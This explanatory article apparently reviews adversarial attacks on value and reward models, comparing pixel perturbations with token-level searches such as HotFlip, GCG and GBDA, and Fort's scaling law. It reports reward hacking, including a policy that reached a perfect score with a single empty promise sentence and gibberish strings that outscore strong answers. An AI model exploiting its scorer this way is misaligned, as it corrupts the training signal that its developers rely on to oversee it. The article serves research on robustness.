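# Adversarial attacks on value models: discrete text compared with continuous inputs

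## Value models, adversarial inputs and the image case

A value model is a machine-learning model that scores or judges how good or acceptable an input is. Examples include software that rates each new forum comment from harmless to abusive, and a research classifier that labels "I kept the wallet I found" as wrong. People build such models because careful human judgment is slow and expensive. An adversarial attack on a value model is a search for inputs that the model scores wrongly. The best-known results concern image classifiers, whose outputs an attacker can flip with changes too small to see. Writers on AI safety have long concluded from those results that a strong optimiser would find inputs that a learned value model wrongly rates highly. But many value models take text as input, and an attacker cannot change a sentence by an amount too small to see, so it is not obvious how much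 of this conclusion applies to them.

The most widely discussed value models are reward models. To build one, a developer shows people pairs of answers to the same question (for example, two ways of getting red wine out of a carpet), records which answer each person prefers, and trains a model to give the preferred answer a higher score. The developer then uses these scores to train a language model, called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

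The score should reproduce the reference judgment, which is usually that of careful human readers. In the carpet example, it is the judgment of someone who knows that bleach removes the carpet's colour along with the wine. The model is useful because its score agrees with the reference judgment on most ordinary inputs. An adversarial input is one that an attacker finds by optimisation and on which the two disagree sharply.

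Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. For example, "carpet" might be one token and "carpeting" two. The model then turns each token into an embedding, a vector of real numbers. Words with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together, so "sofa" is near "couch" and far from "Tuesday". An image's pixel values are already numbers, and an attacker can adjust any of them slightly up or down.

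### Changes too small to see

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) framed the image problem as finding the smallest change to a picture that makes the classifier assign a given wrong label, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the human eye could not tell the resulting pictures from the originals, but the search took a lot of computation.

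Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut it to a single step. They fixed a limit *e* on how far any pixel value may move and asked how much damage fits inside the limit. Write *s(x)* for the score of picture *x*, and ∇*s(x)* for its gradient, the list of numbers giving how fast the score rises as each pixel value rises. The perturbation is then

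*d* = *e* · sign(∇*s(x)*).

The attack changes each pixel value by *e*, up or down, whichever raises the score. The experiments attacked classifiers, so they raised the classifier's measured error instead of a score, but the arithmetic is the same. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a simple linear model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after a perturbation with *e* = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank paper and 1 is full ink. A deeper network that classified all ten digits got 89.4% of the perturbed images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

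A stronger attack repeats the step. It is called projected gradient descent, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard against which they trained and tested networks. The attacker moves a short distance *a* along the sign of the gradient, recomputes the gradient at the new picture, and moves again:

*x*(*t*+1) = Π[ *x*(*t*) + *a* · sign(∇*s*(*x*(*t*))) ].

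Π stands for the projection, which moves any pixel value that has changed by more than *e* from its original value back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The end points lay far apart, yet they reached nearly the same level of error, with no extreme outliers. An attacker's choice of starting point therefore hardly matters on these networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated points with much higher error may still exist where gradient steps fail to reach them.

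Both methods need gradient access, the ability to compute how the score changes with each input number. This requires the model's weights. An attacker with score-only access can only submit inputs and see their scores. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, use the common terms white-box and black-box for roughly this distinction.

### Why tiny changes add up

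Goodfellow and colleagues explained the result using a linear model. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, *w* · *x*. Adding a perturbation *d* changes it by *w* · *d*. If *d* is *e* wherever the weight is positive and −*e* wherever it is negative, every change raises the score, and the total shift is *e* × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of pixel values. The shift therefore grows with the size of the picture, even though *e*, the limit on each pixel value's change, stays fixed.

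A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel. Suppose the average weight is 0.01 and *e* is 1/255, which is one step on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file and too small a change to see. Each value then adds about 0.00004 to the score, and together they add 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. A picture that started at −3 would now score 2.9. If the model turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, the picture's chance of being acceptable rises from 5% to 95%.

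Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. When the sign of each change is random, the contributions mostly cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical shift is about 0.015, nearly four hundred times smaller than the adversarial shift. A classifier can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail on adversarial ones. This is also why training on noise is a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on pictures with random changes of size *e*, it still misclassified 86.2% of the gradient-sign pictures.

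Deep networks are not linear, so the sum is only a guide for them. The explanation assumes that an image and its perturbed version fall in the same region of the network, within which the output is a linear function of the input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found it false. The two fall in different regions, and the output bends more along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The attack still works on deep networks, but this finding weakens the explanation of why it works, and with it the case for estimating a text model's vulnerability by putting a smaller *n* into the formula.

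### The two jobs of the bound

The limit *e* restricts the attacker's search to pictures in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than *e*. It also guarantees that the right answer has not changed, because a human viewer gives the same verdict on any picture that close to the original. An experimenter can therefore count every change in the model's verdict as an error without asking anyone to judge the new picture. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, trace the use of this kind of bound to the intuition that such small changes don't affect human judgement.

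The guarantee holds even when people can see the change. A change of 0.25 in the ink of a digit is easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that people still read the digit without difficulty. The box also excludes some harmless changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel. A viewer would barely notice the shift, but it changes the pixel values of most pictures a great deal.

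Text has no equivalent box. Belinkov and Glass observe that measuring the distance between two inputs and computing a gradient are both straightforward for pixels but difficult for words. Swapping one token can turn "never use bleach" into "always use bleach", so even the tightest limit, one changed token, doesn't guarantee that the reference judgment stays the same. Someone therefore has to assess, case by case, how much each edit changes what the text means to a reader.

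### From pictures to learned values

The argument for extending the image result to value models has three steps. First, any learned scorer rates some inputs far above their worth. Second, training a policy against the scorer reinforces any output that scores highly, whether or not it deserves to. Third, with enough training, the policy will therefore come to produce those overrated inputs.

Versions of this concern predate today's chatbots. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) raised the concern that learned parts of a reward would be vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples, and suggested adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs so that it scores them correctly) as a possible remedy. It described such inputs as only one form of reward hacking, the broader problem of a system collecting reward through loopholes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also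 listed adversarial inputs among the possible sources of these loopholes. A better reward model would close them in principle, but the paper called whether this can work in practice "arguably one of the biggest open questions" about the approach.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, gave a much fuller version in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It argues that most plans for making an advanced AI system safe use a main system that acts in the world and one or more helper systems that train or check it. A reward model is a helper that stands in for a human judge. If the helper is exploitable and the main system's training depends on the helper's score, the two are in an adversarial relationship from the first training step, even if nobody intended it.

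FAR.AI bases the first step of the argument on the record of past attacks. As of early 2023, its researchers knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Their most striking example is their own attack on the Go program KataGo. They trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. FAR.AI does not dwell on the fact that Go positions are discrete. Each point is empty, black or white, so an attacker cannot make the tiny changes that are possible with pixel values. The attack beat KataGo through legal moves, so discreteness alone did not protect it.

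For the third step, FAR.AI argues that the exploiting system need not be sophisticated, because methods for finding adversarial inputs are often far simpler than the networks they defeat. The ordinary training procedure may be enough. An opponent trained from random weights beat KataGo decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% against a hardened version.

The middle step, about what training rewards, varies from scheme to scheme. FAR.AI rated five of them:

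| Training scheme | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Risk of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help the overseer judge, for instance by debating) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning (the system copies demonstrations) | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
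| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification (an imitator improves by putting questions to copies of itself) | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools (tests and inspection of the main system) | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

"Incentive" means that the scheme's training signal favours exploitation. With a reward model it clearly does, because training aims to raise the score that the helper gives. Imitation learning trains the model to match a set of demonstrations, and the nearest equivalent of hacking is overfitting to them, which is fairly harmless. Auditing tools fall in between. They supply no training signal, but they create some incentive when a developer adjusts the training after a model fails a test and then tries again. FAR.AI labels the whole table subjective. The incentive column is more trustworthy because it mostly follows from how each scheme works, while the ability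 column is a guess about systems that nobody had built.

A well-known reply is that collecting new human ratings during training will correct each exploit as it appears. FAR.AI agrees that this helps but doubts that the raters can keep up.

### What the argument needs

The image attacks above are constrained, meaning that the attacker may change a given input only in ways that leave its reference judgment the same. An unconstrained attack searches for any input with a wrongly high score. Gilmer and colleagues list five sets of rules for attackers, ranging from changes that no human could detect, through inputs that must keep some content or merely look unsuspicious, to inputs with no restriction at all. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to stay undetectable and found no compelling example. For instance, pirates who stream a boxing match crop the picture to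 get past a copyright filter, which their viewers accept, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

A policy in training is much closer to the unconstrained end. It writes its answer from scratch, so it has no original to preserve, and maximising a score does not require concealment. Developers may add restrictions such as a KL penalty, which reduces the reward for output that would have been improbable under the model the policy started from. This penalty limits how unusual the text is, but does not require it to resemble a correctly scored answer.

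Nobody can hide an adversarial edit in a sentence as they could in a photograph. This is a real obstacle for a spammer who must get a particular message past a filter without changing its meaning, but it doesn't answer the argument about value models. That argument requires only that the optimiser can reach a wrongly high score, even for a glaringly bad answer.

Whether such inputs exist is easier to settle than whether a search can reach them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if increasing it can never decrease the true reward. It proves that, over the set of all policies, no proxy is unhackable except in trivial cases. The paper concludes that preventing hacking while optimising a reward requires limiting the available policies or the optimisation. Some gap between the two rewards is therefore nearly certain, and safety depends on the search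 not reaching it.

Even for one model, the difficulty of finding high-scoring adversarial inputs can vary enormously with the search method. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran unconstrained attacks on AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which alters pictures at random, keeps those with the best scores and repeats, so it needs score-only access. When it altered raw pixel values, the median score was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although pictures for 45 of the categories reached 99% or more. They then had it alter a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which yields pictures full of symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 rounds the median was 88.11%, about what natural photographs get, and a person shown the pictures without the labels would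 not have named the objects. Gradient ascent on the same network, with access to the weights, produced mostly unrecognisable pictures with scores of 99.99%.

At the other extreme, an attacker may not need to search. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier, and for 98.35% of them it assigned some digit a probability above 50%.

The distinction also matters when interpreting a successful defence. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their networks with the fooling pictures as a separate category. For the digit classifier, fifteen rounds of retraining did not help. For the photograph classifier, the median score of newly evolved pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Yet the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, made with the same kind of formula, into the fooling category. It had learned the look of one generator's output, which protects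 well against that generator but is little evidence of protection against gradient ascent or any other search.

It is therefore safest to assume that a reward model that reads text overrates some answers, so the main question is whether an attacker can find them. A search over tokens might mostly stall, as the evolutionary search on raw pixels did, or it might avoid stalling, as other searches did. That depends first on how finely the choice of tokens can control the numbers inside the model.

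## How much control tokens, embeddings and images give an attacker

A language model splits text into tokens and looks up each token's embedding in a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and embeddings of 512 numbers, the table has 50,000 rows and 512 columns. These numbers are fixed after training, so an attacker who edits the text can only change which rows the model receives. For example, if the attacker misspells "bleach" as "blaech", the tokenizer may split the word into "bl", "ae" and "ch", and the model then receives three unrelated rows instead of one.

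Each position in the text can therefore hold only one of 50,000 points in a 512-dimensional space. *GPT Understands, Too* (2021) describes trained word embeddings as "highly discrete" for this reason. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) points out that each text has exactly one set of embeddings, but infinitely many vectors lie closer to a given token's embedding than to any other token's. Vectors that share a nearest token can make the model do quite different tasks, so an attack that works in the continuous space may fail once the attacker rounds each vector to its nearest token.

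Picture files are discrete too, since they usually store each value as one of 256 brightness levels. But those levels are evenly spaced and close together, so an attacker can compute an ideal perturbation in decimals and then round it. Rounding shifts each value by at most half a step. Token embeddings aren't spaced this way, so although the gradient at "bleach" shows which direction would raise the score, the nearest token in roughly that direction may be far away and have some other effect.

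### Counting the choices

Bits give a common unit for comparing these inputs. A choice among *N* options carries log₂ *N* bits, so one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits. An embedding of 512 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, carries 8,192 bits, about 525 times as many.

| What the attacker chooses | Nominal bits |
|---|---|
| One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 16 |
| One embedding of 512 numbers | 8,192 |
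| A text of 100 tokens | 1,600 |
| 100 embeddings of 512 numbers | 819,200 |
| A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels | 1.2 million |
| Changes to that picture of at most one brightness step per value | 239,000 |

The attacker in the last row may only make invisible changes to somebody else's photograph, but still has about 150 times as many bits as someone who writes 100 tokens freely. The gap is much wider if the writer must also preserve the meaning of an existing text, because ten words, each with four acceptable variants, give only 20 bits in total.

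These counts are only upper bounds on the attacker's control. A model may respond in the same way to millions of slightly different vectors, in which case most of the nominal bits give the attacker no control. Experiments are needed to measure how much control a bit of input gives.

### Fort's scaling law

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, ran that experiment. He hypothesised that models are vulnerable because the attacker controls far more input dimensions than the output has. Each possible output corresponds to a region of the input space. If there are fewer outputs than dimensions, the regions for all the outputs can meet close to any given point, so a small change to the input can produce whichever output the attacker wants, but most regions cannot be neighbours if the outputs far outnumber the dimensions.

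Image classifiers are poorly suited to testing this because they have at most thousands of classes. Fort instead treated a language model as a classifier whose "class" is the next *t* tokens it writes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power *t* classes, and the experimenter can choose any *t*.

Each trial began with a context of random tokens and a random target of *t* tokens. The attacker could add anything to the embeddings of the first *a* tokens, and used up to 300 steps of gradient descent to make the target the model's top choice at every position. Fort then found the longest target that succeeded half the time, *t*max. It grew in proportion to the number of embeddings under attack:

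*t*max = *k* · *a*.

The constant *k* is the number of output tokens that an attacker can control with one embedding. Fort also tested attacks that could change only a fraction *f* of the numbers in each embedding, and attacks in which one perturbation had to force *n* different targets after *n* different contexts. The results fitted *t*max = *k* · *f* · *a* / *n*, as the hypothesis predicts.

To compare models, he converted *k* into the number of input bits that the attacker must control for each output bit. With *D* numbers per embedding and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, this is 16*D* / (*k* · log₂ *V*). For the smallest Pythia model it is 8,192 / (24.2 × 15.6), or 21.7. (Fort's paper prints 2,048 in place of 8,192 at one point, but the ratio of about 0.002 between token bits and embedding bits that he goes on to use agrees with 8,192.)

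| Model | Numbers per embedding | Output tokens dictated per embedding (*k*) | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M parameters | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia, 160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia, 410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia, 1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1, 1.3B | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5, 1.3B | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
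| TinyStories, 33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Fort calls the last column surprisingly constant, and his abstract gives the range as roughly 16 to 25. That range fits the Pythia family, but the other three models need between 27 and 49 bits, and Phi-1 is three times as resistant as the Pythia model with the same embedding size. Embedding size still predicts the attacker's control to within a factor of about three, which is impressive for models whose parameter counts differ by a factor of 85.

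The distance between the attacked embedding and the target matters little. On the smallest Pythia model, separating them by up to 100 random tokens made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens between them, one attacked embedding still controlled about 8 target tokens.

The linear law is better evidence about how much an attacker can control than about how small a change the attacker needs. Fort put no limit on the size of the perturbation and lists size-limited attacks as future work. We would expect a linear law if each embedding could carry a fixed amount of information into the model, whether or not inputs that produce different outputs lie close to ordinary ones. The experiment therefore supports estimating an attacker's control by counting bits, but it doesn't establish that surplus dimensions are why invisible changes fool image classifiers.

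### Later tests of the law

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured the same quantity in research on compression. They placed one free vector in front of a text and optimised it until a frozen model could reproduce the text from it. Capacity again grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, though Llama-3.2-1B's capacity was somewhat below the linear trend. With a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words.

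They also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed. For random words, dividing the vector's nominal bits by that figure gives about 14 input bits per output bit for Llama-3.1-8B and 24 to 30 for three Pythia models. Fort's values for the same Pythia models range from 15 to 22. The law's form and rough scale therefore also held for a newer, larger model, but the constant depends on the method.

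Kuratov and colleagues found that the limit on how much text a vector can make a model produce depends on how hard the text is for the model to predict, and hardly at all on its length or subject. A vector can therefore produce more tokens of ordinary prose than of random words, because the model can already predict part of the prose.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter criterion than Kuratov and colleagues, who had accepted 99% accuracy with the correct preceding text supplied at each step. When Llama-3.1-8B had to continue from its own output instead, it got only 40% of the tokens right on average, because one early mistake makes everything after it go wrong. However, requiring perfect reproduction lowered the capacity surprisingly little, to about 1,438 tokens.

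The same work shows that the constant depends on more than embedding size. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers, retrained it briefly and measured again. The vector stayed the same size, but it held 97 tokens with one layer, 400 with four and 1,438 with all 32. Part of this difference may arise because the shallower models predict English less well, which leaves more for the vector to specify. Even so, Fort's formula seems to need an added term for depth.

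Two further findings help to explain why the continuous space is so much easier to attack. First, when Tarasov and colleagues optimised vectors for the same text under different settings, the vectors ended up far apart and nearly at right angles to one another, so there are many widely spread solutions. Second, the optimised vectors damaged the model's other abilities. Putting one in front of the question cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a four-way multiple-choice test of common sense from 62% to about 41%, and on a written-answer exam several models produced no valid answers at all. A random vector did almost no harm on that exam, so an unfamiliar input is not enough on its own to break the model, as is also the case with random noise on photographs.

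### Tokens against embeddings

For a direct comparison, Fort attacked the smallest Pythia model by replacing the first *a* tokens of random 40-token contexts. The search went through those positions once, trying every token in the vocabulary at each and keeping the best. To succeed in half the attempts, the attacker had to control 11.7 tokens to force one output token, 16.7 to force two and 33.4 to force four.

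That is 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120 output tokens per replaced token. Fort averages the three to 0.12 and concludes that controlling one output token takes about 8 replaced tokens, compared with 1/24 of one token's embedding. The average is questionable because he weighted the estimates "using the squares of their errors", which gives 0.12 only if the less certain estimates count for more. The usual practice is to give them less weight, which yields 0.093, or about 11 replaced tokens per output token.

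The correction helps Fort's main claim that a bit of input gives an attacker a similar amount of control through tokens or embeddings. Input and output tokens carry the same number of bits, so 8.3 input tokens per output token is also 8.3 input bits per output bit. Embeddings need 21.7, or 2.6 times as many. With the corrected figure of 11 tokens, the gap shrinks to a factor of two. Tokens are more efficient per bit either way, which Fort finds natural because the model was trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. The gap might even come from how the bits are counted, because if the model in effect responds to only half of the 16 bits in each embedding number, the figure for embeddings also drops to about 11.

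Total influence matters more to an attacker than the rate. One embedding has as much influence as 200 to 280 well-chosen tokens. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that attacks on embeddings succeed orders of magnitude faster than earlier attacks on tokens.

Tokens gave a similar amount of control over a model a hundred times larger. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for short prompts that make a model follow a given passage with a chosen token. On Falcon-7b, with up to 10 prompt tokens, they succeeded for 46% of targets drawn evenly across the model's ranking of next tokens, from most to least likely. They succeeded for 97% when the target was the passage's true next word. The 46% is close to Fort's result, which was 11.7 tokens for 50%. Both searches may have missed prompts that work, so tokens could give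 more control than these results show.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for a single self-attention layer, the part of a language model that moves information between positions. The attacker wants to turn the layer's output vector towards a target by choosing *a* input vectors. This is impossible if the part of the original output at right angles to the target is longer than *a* · *g*. The limit grows in proportion to *a*, as in Fort's law. The factor *g* grows as *M* · exp(*cM*), where *M* is the length of the longest vector the attacker supplies and *c* depends on the layer and the fixed text. Tokens come from a fixed table, which caps *M*, but an attacker who writes vectors directly avoids this cap. In practice, most models rescale vectors before each attention layer, which removes much of this advantage.

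Few attackers can write vectors directly, because most systems accept only text. Fort names two exceptions. Some systems retrieve documents and feed them to the model as vectors, and many models that read pictures convert them into vectors that are placed among the text embeddings. An attacker who controls the document store or the picture gets some of the continuous control that text input doesn't allow.

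### What a one-bit verdict would take

The models in these experiments wrote text, but a value model that gives a yes-or-no verdict outputs only one bit. On Fort's hypothesis, that makes it about the easiest possible target. If an attacker needs 8 to 25 input bits to control each output bit, one or two tokens would be enough to flip the verdict. A text of 100 tokens has 1,600 bits, at least 64 times as many as the attack would need.

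This extrapolation is illustrative and could be wrong for several reasons. Fort's models are small and date from 2023 or earlier, and he tested tokens on only one of them. Writing a token is also a different task from scoring an answer. His smallest target was a whole token, about 16 bits, and the attacker needed the most control per bit there, so the linear relationship may not hold down to one bit. The one-bit figure also assumes that the model is undecided. If the model gives a dreadful answer a one-in-a-million chance of being acceptable, changing its verdict takes a much larger push.

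Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) provide something close to a test in *Reward Under Attack*. They attacked process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, using flawed answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding a single free vector to the end of the solutions raised the average score substantially. A single real token raised it only from 0.237 to 0.289, while fifty tokens raised it to 0.576 and a hundred to 0.954.

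One token was therefore not enough, but the same addition had to work on eight solutions at once. Under Fort's law, that counts as eight output bits, which would take roughly 4 to 13 tokens. Tiwari and colleagues did not test any length between 1 and 50 tokens, so their result for this model is compatible with the law.

The results for the larger models are harder to reconcile with it. On Skywork's 7-billion-parameter version, the best average score was 0.352, up from 0.287. On a Qwen model of the same size, every addition left the score below its starting value. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model resists because its overall score is the score of the worst step. But a failed search does not prove that no bad input exists. When they trained a policy against the same Qwen model, the policy soon reached a perfect score by writing only one sentence, about ten tokens long, that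 promised to solve the problem step by step.

Discreteness thus greatly reduces an attacker's options but doesn't eliminate them. There are about 2^1600 texts of 100 tokens. If only one in 2^100 fooled a given value model, there would still be 2^1500 such texts, although an attacker who tried texts at random would almost certainly never find one. Guided searches do better. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce meaningless strings of tokens, using only a leading reward model's scores as feedback. In their two versions of the attack, 97.6% and 100% of the strings outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

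## Searching for a bad input one token at a time

To find a text that a value model overrates, an attacker has to search the texts they are allowed to write for one with the highest possible score. Search methods for text differ mainly in how they select which token replacements to try.

### Counting the edits and their cost

Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 128,000. The attacker can replace any of the 100 tokens with any of 127,999 others, so there are about 12.8 million single swaps. There are 4,950 ways to pick two positions, so there are about 8 × 10^13 double swaps.

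The attacker has to run the model once (a forward pass) to learn the score of each of these texts. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attacker's effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications the attack needs. A forward pass takes about 2*NL* FLOPs for a model with *N* parameters and a text of *L* tokens. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as many. Unlike running time, this count doesn't depend on the hardware.

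For a value model with 8 billion parameters, on a processor that manages 10^14 operations per second, the costs are as follows.

| What the attacker scores | Texts | FLOPs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text of 100 tokens | 1 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 0.016 seconds |
| Every single swap | 1.28 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^19 | 57 hours |
| Every double swap | 8 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 41,000 years |

An attacker could check every single swap over a long weekend, but would then know only the best first move.

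The amount of computation matters more when comparing attacks on text than attacks on images. Researchers can compare image attacks fairly by giving each the same limit on pixel changes. Text has no such limit, so, as *AdversariaLLM* (2025) explains, they compare text attacks by the number of queries, the running time or the FLOPs that each one uses.

The attacker can shrink the problem by allowing only a few replacements for each word. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses the example "I like to eat lunch in this cafe" and gives two or three alternatives for each of six words. That makes 14 single swaps and 1,296 sentences in total, including "I love to have brunch in this eatery", and a computer can score them all in seconds. But each additional word multiplies the total, so a text of 100 words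 with two alternatives for each has about 5 × 10^47 versions.

Lei and colleagues proved that finding the best combination of swaps is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The problem is hard because swaps interact. Suppose a value model scores "This cleaner is rarely harmful" slightly above "This cleaner is always safe". An attacker who starts from "always safe" and swaps one word at a time must pass through either "rarely safe" or "always harmful", both of which score badly. A greedy search, which repeatedly makes the best single change available, therefore never reaches "rarely harmful".

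Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result if swaps have diminishing returns, meaning that a swap never adds more after other swaps than it would have added before them. Lei and colleagues showed that two simplified kinds of neural network have this property. Their proofs don't cover the language models behind today's reward models, and the cleaner example shows how easily ordinary language could violate the condition.

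### Using the gradient to rank swaps

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to estimate the effect of every single swap at once. Let *g* be the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at one position in the text. If the score were a straight-line function of the embedding, replacing the old token with a new one would change it by

predicted gain = (*e*new − *e*old) · *g*,

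where *e*new and *e*old are the two tokens' embeddings. One forward and one backward pass give *g* at all 100 positions. Multiplying by the embedding table then gives a prediction for each of the 12.8 million swaps. The whole calculation costs little more than three forward passes.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that reads news articles character by character, but the arithmetic is the same for tokens. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about Soweto's centenary switched the classifier's label from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%). To combine several changes, they used a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising edited texts at each step and tries another change to each. By changing up to a tenth of the characters, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles.

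But a swap often changes the embedding too much for the gradient to predict the effect reliably. In an invented example where each embedding has two numbers, an attacker wants to raise the score of "Simply pour bleach on the wine stain", which is bad advice for a carpet, without changing the advice. The gradient at "Simply" is (2, −1).

| Replacement for "Simply" | Change in embedding | Predicted gain | Real gain |
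|---|---|---|---|
| "Carefully" | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = +2 | −0.5 |
| "Calmly" | (1, 1) | 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = +1 | +0.8 |
| "Quickly" | (0, 1) | 2 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 | +1.1 |

"Carefully" is predicted to raise the score most but actually lowers it, because the slope changes partway through the jump. Lei and colleagues expect such errors because many networks contain functions whose slope changes abruptly, and because even the embeddings of synonyms may not be close together.

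HotFlip ranks swaps by the prediction alone, so here it would choose "Carefully" and lower the score by half a point. Later methods based on HotFlip use the prediction only to make a shortlist, then run the model on each shortlisted text and keep the one that scores highest. With "Carefully" and "Calmly" on the shortlist, the attacker picks "Calmly" and raises the score by 0.8. "Quickly" would have raised it more, but it wasn't shortlisted because its prediction was negative.

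The best-known descendant is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. In the version that Ehghaghi and colleagues describe, each step uses one backward pass to find the 256 most promising replacements at each position. The attacker draws 128 of these swaps at random, scores each resulting text exactly, makes the best swap and repeats. A step takes about as much compute as 131 forward passes. For the 100-token text, each step checks one in every 100,000 single swaps and uses roughly that fraction of the compute needed to check them all.

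### Mixing tokens and then choosing

Another approach is to make the choice of token continuous, optimise it much like a picture, and convert the result back into text. At each position, the attacker assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The model receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If a position is 70% "tea" and 30% "coffee", its embedding lies on the line between the two, nearer to "tea". A small change in the probabilities changes the score only slightly, so gradient methods work again. For the 100-token text, the attacker can adjust 12.8 million numbers at every step.

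*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack called GBDA based on this idea. At every step, GBDA adds random noise to the settings behind the probabilities and sharpens the result, so that each mix comes close to a single token. After the optimisation, it draws whole texts from the final probabilities. Some of these texts may fail even if the mixture succeeded, so it keeps drawing until one works or it reaches a maximum number of tries. On a news-topic classifier, GBDA cut accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for a leading method that used only scores.

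*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) adapts the standard image attack instead. The possible probability lists form a shape called a simplex. With three tokens, it is a triangle whose corners are single tokens and whose other points are mixtures. A gradient step usually lands outside the triangle, so the attacker moves to the nearest point on it. If a step produces 0.7 for "tea", 0.5 for "coffee" and −0.1 for "soup", the nearest valid list is 0.6, 0.4 and 0. This removes "soup" from the mixture, and over many steps the same process removes most of the vocabulary. In one run, it narrowed about 65,000 possible tokens per position to about 10.

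A further adjustment pushes the mixture away from the middle of the triangle and towards a corner. The attacker then takes the most probable token at each position, scores the resulting real text, and keeps the best one so far. Because the method checks a real text at every step, it doesn't depend on a single conversion at the end. But Geisler and colleagues report that many steps can pass without a better text, and that working texts seem much harder to find than working mixtures.

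Rounding an optimised mixture of tokens to a single token can lose the whole gain in score. In an invented example, "hot" sits at −1 and "cold" at +1 on a line, and the score is 1 − *x*², where *x* is the position on the line. An equal mixture of the two words sits at 0 and scores 1, the maximum, but rounding it to either word reduces the score to 0.

The other problem arises when positions depend on each other. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" both score well, and the optimiser splits the weight equally between "New" and "Los" in one position and between "York" and "Angeles" in the next. If the attacker draws each token independently, half the draws give "New Angeles" or "Los York". In longer text, more tokens have to match in this way at once.

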